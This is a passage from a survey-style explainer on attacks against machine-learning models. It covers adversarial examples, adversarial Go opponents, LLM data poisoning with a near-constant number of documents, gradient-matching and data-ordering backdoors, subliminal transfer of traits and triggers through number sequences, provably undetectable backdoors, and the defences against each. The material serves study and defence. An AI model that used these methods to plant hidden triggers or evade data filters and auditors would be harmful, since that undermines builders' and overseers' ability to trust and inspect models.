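The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn the task. They also cite Goh, who found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled dataset, but only enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the result with fixed labels, because the visible information there points to the wrong class.

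Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call the account widely accepted but incomplete. They trained four more copies of each network with different random seeds and checked whether an attack on the first also changed the answers of the others. They took attacks that did so to be using patterns in the data, and called the rest bugs of that particular network, which makes them a result of underspecification. Very small alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data. When the researchers slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured the images, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but those designed not to transfer to other networks went back to the original label 85.7% of the time.

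Gorton and Lewis (2025) say there is no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples and propose another in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps normally cause little interference, because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, so that their combined interference looks like a strong signal for a feature that is absent from the input. Gorton and Lewis think this also explains the relabelling experiment, because the alterations would contain combinations of useful features.

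In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made attacks easier and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Their account, which concerns how a network stores patterns, is partly compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns the patterns in the data. But it seems to explain attacks that transfer between networks only if features overlap in similar ways in separately trained networks. For now, the relabelling result is the strongest evidence that many attacks exploit real regularities, though Crawford and colleagues give good reason to think that some do not.

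### Why average skill gives so little protection

Average-case performance weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance depends on the input that does most harm, however rare. If p(s) is the share of ordinary games that lead to situation s and e(s) is the program's chance of losing because of an error there, then

average loss = sum over s of p(s) · e(s), but worst-case loss = max over s of e(s).

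Suppose a program mishandles every ring, and rings decide one game in a thousand. Fixing the weakness would improve its results by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a developer would need about a million evenly matched games just to reduce the margin of error to that size. But an opponent who can steer most games towards a ring raises the probability of that situation, p(s), close to 1, and the program's skill in other positions then hardly matters.

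Self-play trains the program against an opponent that plays to win, and idealised versions lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, though, the opponent shares the program's blind spots. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither attacks it, and the games do not expose the error. More search helps only partly, because the network that misjudges the ring also selects the lines to examine and evaluates them.

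Both Go studies suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which is a plausible improvement. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter that such methods generally produced agents harder to exploit than one trained by a simpler method. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

The attacker also has an advantage in computation, because an attack needs only one weakness. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a defender who wants to find every weakness before attackers do needs a very large amount. Wu expects each attacker to find one or two weaknesses somewhat arbitrarily and then stop looking, which leaves the developer with little information about the rest.

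A Go program should be easy to defend, because the attacker can make only legal moves, the rules define every mistake, and better play in rare positions need not make the program worse in common ones. With images, adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy because it discourages the network from using patterns that do predict the label. Keeping a model's network secret would make it harder to train an attacker directly, but might not prevent an attack. The expert who learned from the games against KataGo later beat Leela Zero in the same way, while that program used 100,000 visits per move.

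## Attackers who choose the training data, its order or the starting weights

The opponents that beat KataGo had to find a weakness in its trained network, but an attacker who can interfere with training can create one. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary test data do not contain the trigger, so the attacker can choose how the model responds to it without lowering the scores that the builders check.

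What an inspector could notice depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What an inspector of the training data would find |
|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | some documents | the trigger and the behaviour, in a tiny share of the documents |
| Indirect poisoning | some documents | strange text, but neither the trigger nor the behaviour |
| Data ordering | the sequence or selection of examples | the original dataset, unaltered |
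| Subliminal learning | the model that writes the data | harmless material, such as lists of numbers |
| Tampered randomness | the random numbers behind the starting weights | the original dataset, unaltered |

### A near-constant number of documents

In direct poisoning, an attacker puts the unwanted behaviour into the training text. Language models learn from web pages, which almost anyone can write, so the main question is how many pages an attacker needs. Researchers used to estimate this as a share of the data, which made large models look safe. For example, an attacker who needed 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens would have to supply 260 million tokens.

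Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the poisoned share of the training data mattered very little. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

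Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. One reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another is probably that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides no evidence against the poisoned documents. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could not learn about coins elsewhere from extra levels with the coin at the end.

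The behaviours in these experiments were simple, and more complex ones might need more documents. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

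### A secret that appears nowhere in the text

A builder cannot detect indirect poisoning by searching the training text for a suspected trigger. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the training text contained neither.

Their method relies on the fact that training text affects a model only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. Very different texts can push in similar directions. If g is the gradient that the secret prompt and response would produce, a poisoner can look for other text with a gradient h for which

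cos(g, h)

is as large as possible. Training on that text then changes the model roughly as training on the secret would have.

The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion weights. The poison made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens and did not noticeably change their scores on standard benchmarks. Putting the secret itself into the training text worked even better, but a builder can block a model from repeating that text word for word.

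Bouaziz and colleagues propose the method mainly as a mark of ownership. A publisher adds poisoned text to a dataset before releasing it, and later gives the secret prompt to any model that may have trained on the dataset without permission. The publisher draws the tokens of the secret response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136. For a model that never saw the dataset, the chance that any given one of these tokens is among its 20 most likely continuations is 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. The chance of this happening for five out of five tokens is about 10⁻¹⁷. In the strongest result, the probability of a false match was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

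This makes a false accusation very unlikely, but a dishonest builder can easily escape detection, because the poisoned text reads like a jumble of unrelated words and a standard quality filter rated every sample as low quality. The publisher also needs to know how the builder's model divides text into tokens, and cannot mark a dataset that is already public. The experiments stopped at 1.4 billion weights, so it is unclear whether a fixed number of documents would work for larger models, as it does with direct poisoning.

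### The same examples in a different order

An attacker can also influence training by changing only the order of the examples. Gradient descent usually processes examples in small groups, called batches, and adjusts the weights after each batch. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the order affects the result.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 4, and each example moves it halfway towards the value that suits that example best. That value is 10 for one example and 0 for the other. If the example with the value 10 comes first, the weight goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3.5. If the other comes first, it goes from 4 to 2 and then to 6.

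Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use a general formula for this effect. After one pass through N batches, with starting weights θ₁, step size η and a loss Lⱼ for batch j, the weights are

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + smaller terms.

Here ∇L is the gradient and ∇²L describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Only the double sum depends on the order of the batches, because it pairs each batch with the ones before it. In the example, the rest of the formula gives 5, and the double sum subtracts 1.5 or adds 1, depending on the order. Builders normally shuffle their data so that each batch is, on average, a fair sample of the whole. An attacker can choose an order in which the departures from that average reinforce each other.

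The experimenters attacked networks that classify small photographs into ten kinds. Normal training gave 90.5% accuracy on test photographs, and rearranging whole batches reduced it to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker instead sorted individual photographs into new batches by how badly a model predicted them, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Interfering with a single pass through the training data could still have an effect 90 passes later. Rearranging whole batches did much less damage when the software drew new batches for every pass, and it hardly affected a model that classified news articles.

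A builder would notice most of these losses. Backdoors are harder to spot. Shumailov and colleagues planted them using the same principle as indirect poisoning, by choosing ordinary, correctly labelled photographs whose combined gradient was close to that of photographs containing a trigger pattern. The table gives results for the more successful of their patterns.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Photographs with the trigger that get the attacker's label |
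|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.6% | 10.9% |
| Photographs with the trigger added | 73.3% | 99.7% |
| Selected ordinary photographs, attacker can see the model | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Selected ordinary photographs, attacker cannot see the model | 80.2% | 56.3% |

With a different pattern, the last two rates were only 34% and 18%. Calling this an attack on data order is also slightly misleading, because the attacker may repeat some photographs and leave others out. A log of the examples in each batch could therefore expose it. The attacker has to control something between the stored data and the model, such as the disk, the file system or the software that shuffles the examples. The experiments used fairly small networks, so they do not show how well the attack would work on a large language model.

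Later work has mostly been about prevention. Two years after the attack, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) listed only one other attack that exploited randomness in training, which manipulated the random alterations that builders make to training images. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) lists other places where an attacker could interfere, including the split between training and validation data and the choice of starting weights.

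Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to show where their randomness came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a way to do so. A seed derived from the dataset and a certified random number fixes the order of the examples, and the starting weights must also be certifiably random. An auditor can then check that the trainer used the required order. A trainer cannot adapt the data to a known order, because changing a single bit of one example produces a completely different order. The protection depends on the dataset being large enough that nobody can try variations until they find a useful order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses publicly verifiable random batches to counter a related fraud, in which a trainer selects batches to fake a record of its training.

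### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that the preference passed between models that shared a base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

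Cloud and colleagues also proved that a shared starting point makes some transfer likely. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + d. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts change by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a gradient step to close this gap. With squared error, that step is proportional to JᵀJd, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is proportional to

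dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|².

This square is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's outputs on the prompts have changed. The student's first step therefore goes partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons, so the overlap could just as well be negative.

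*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a first step near the shared starting point. Later steps may take the student in other directions, especially if the teacher has moved far. The proof also concerns the teacher's change as a whole, so it cannot guarantee that a particular trait will pass to the student.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how the starting weights affect whether a student model picks up a skill from its teacher. They trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to unrelated questions and removed examples with words about counting or spelling. After training on these answers, a student with the same starting weights as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%. Nemotron, a student from a different model family, scored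 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its own control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

Even a backdoor can pass from a teacher model to its student through number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Their students, trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which give much more information than the numbers alone. A student trained on just the numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and reached 17.0% at best.

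Transfer does not always require shared weights. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and its preference can pass to unrelated models. Later investigations found that the answers still contained subtle hints of the preference, so this is probably closer to ordinary learning from text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between different base models through number sequences.

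### Restrictions that strengthen the hidden trait

A student's inductive bias determines whether it fits the teacher's numbers by memorising them or by becoming more like the teacher. Feng and colleagues changed this bias with regularisation, which means restrictions and penalties that discourage complicated solutions. Builders use regularisation partly to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much, so one might expect it to suppress hidden traits.

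Restricting how fine-tuning could change the student model's weights strengthened the transfer of the teacher's preference. One common restriction, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), allows fine-tuning to change each weight matrix in only a few directions (the number of directions is called the rank). After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student of rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with no restriction. Penalties on the size of the changes also strengthened the transfer.

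More data had the same effect, and with 500,000 sequences even the unrestricted student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times was much less effective for students of high rank. Feng and colleagues suggest that memorising gets more complicated with every new sequence, whereas a slight shift towards the teacher accounts for all of them at once. A preference for simple solutions would therefore favour the hidden trait.

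This result also helps to settle a dispute over whether transfer depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models without LoRA. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at middle ranks, but it disappeared once they chose a suitable step size for each rank. With larger datasets, they also found transfer without LoRA.

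Nief and colleagues also trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in about 13% when given none. An auditor who left out the instructions could easily have missed the trait, much as ordinary questions fail to reveal misalignment that appears only with a cue.

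Most of these studies used simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues suspect that complex traits may need less regularisation to transfer well. They also tested a method, introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues, that selects examples from an existing dataset without adding new ones. It scores each example by how much a hidden instruction would favour it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A student trained on the selection can acquire the preference in the hidden instruction. An inspector would find only genuine examples, as with the photographs that Shumailov and colleagues selected.

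### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better tests cannot expose planted behaviour in some models, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

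Their first result holds for any classifier, provided the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

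Their other main result holds even when the bank has much more information, including the complete model and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen waves and then learns how to combine the results. The company uses the correct algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, from a different assumption of the same kind.

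An "efficient" test here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a much slower test might succeed. Cryptographers widely believe the assumptions but have not proved them. The result about full inspection also does not cover deep networks or language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. For the models it does cover, it rules out every efficient test, including those not yet invented. It also means that efficient tests cannot always distinguish a perfectly robust model from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

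### What each defence can stop

Filtering works when poisoned data look unusual. A quality filter would have removed all the indirect poison that Bouaziz and colleagues made, and would probably catch documents full of gibberish. It works much less well against hidden traits. In phantom transfer, a language model was given the preference to look for and removed every answer in which it detected a hint of it, but the student model still picked up the preference.

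Rewriting the data may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing data containing written reasoning did not reliably both stop the trait from transferring and preserve what the student was supposed to learn. Its own method, liminal training, reduced the average transfer.

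Provenance, the record of where data came from, can supply facts that the data do not reveal. For subliminal learning, it helps to know which model wrote the data and whether the student shares that model's starting weights. Feng and colleagues add that auditors should ask how builders will use a dataset, since the same data can have little effect in one training setup and a strong effect in another. Provenance is less useful for web text, because a reputable site may carry an attacker's edits. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

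Controlling the randomness in training prevents attacks on data order and starting weights. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or the company could prove that it drew them honestly and followed the agreed algorithm. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training itself. They also require the bank to specify the algorithm, which is difficult if it hired the company for its expertise. Honest randomness does not protect against poisoned documents, since those in Souly and colleagues' study were already scattered at random.

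Independent retraining, in which someone else trains the model again with their own starting weights and data order, removes any tampering with the first model's randomness, but the new model will learn from the same poisoned documents. Starting from a different base model should also prevent most subliminal transfer. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes repeated training as a way to detect backdoors. Comparisons between the resulting models have to allow for the differences that D'Amour and colleagues measured between untampered runs, and few organisations could afford to train a large language model twice. Extra training on trusted data costs less, and it weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

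Another option is to inspect the finished weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only the weights to identify the hidden trait of nearly every student they examined. These were simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and nobody had tried to hide them from this kind of inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues advise anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer to assume that it may contain a backdoor, even if no test finds one.
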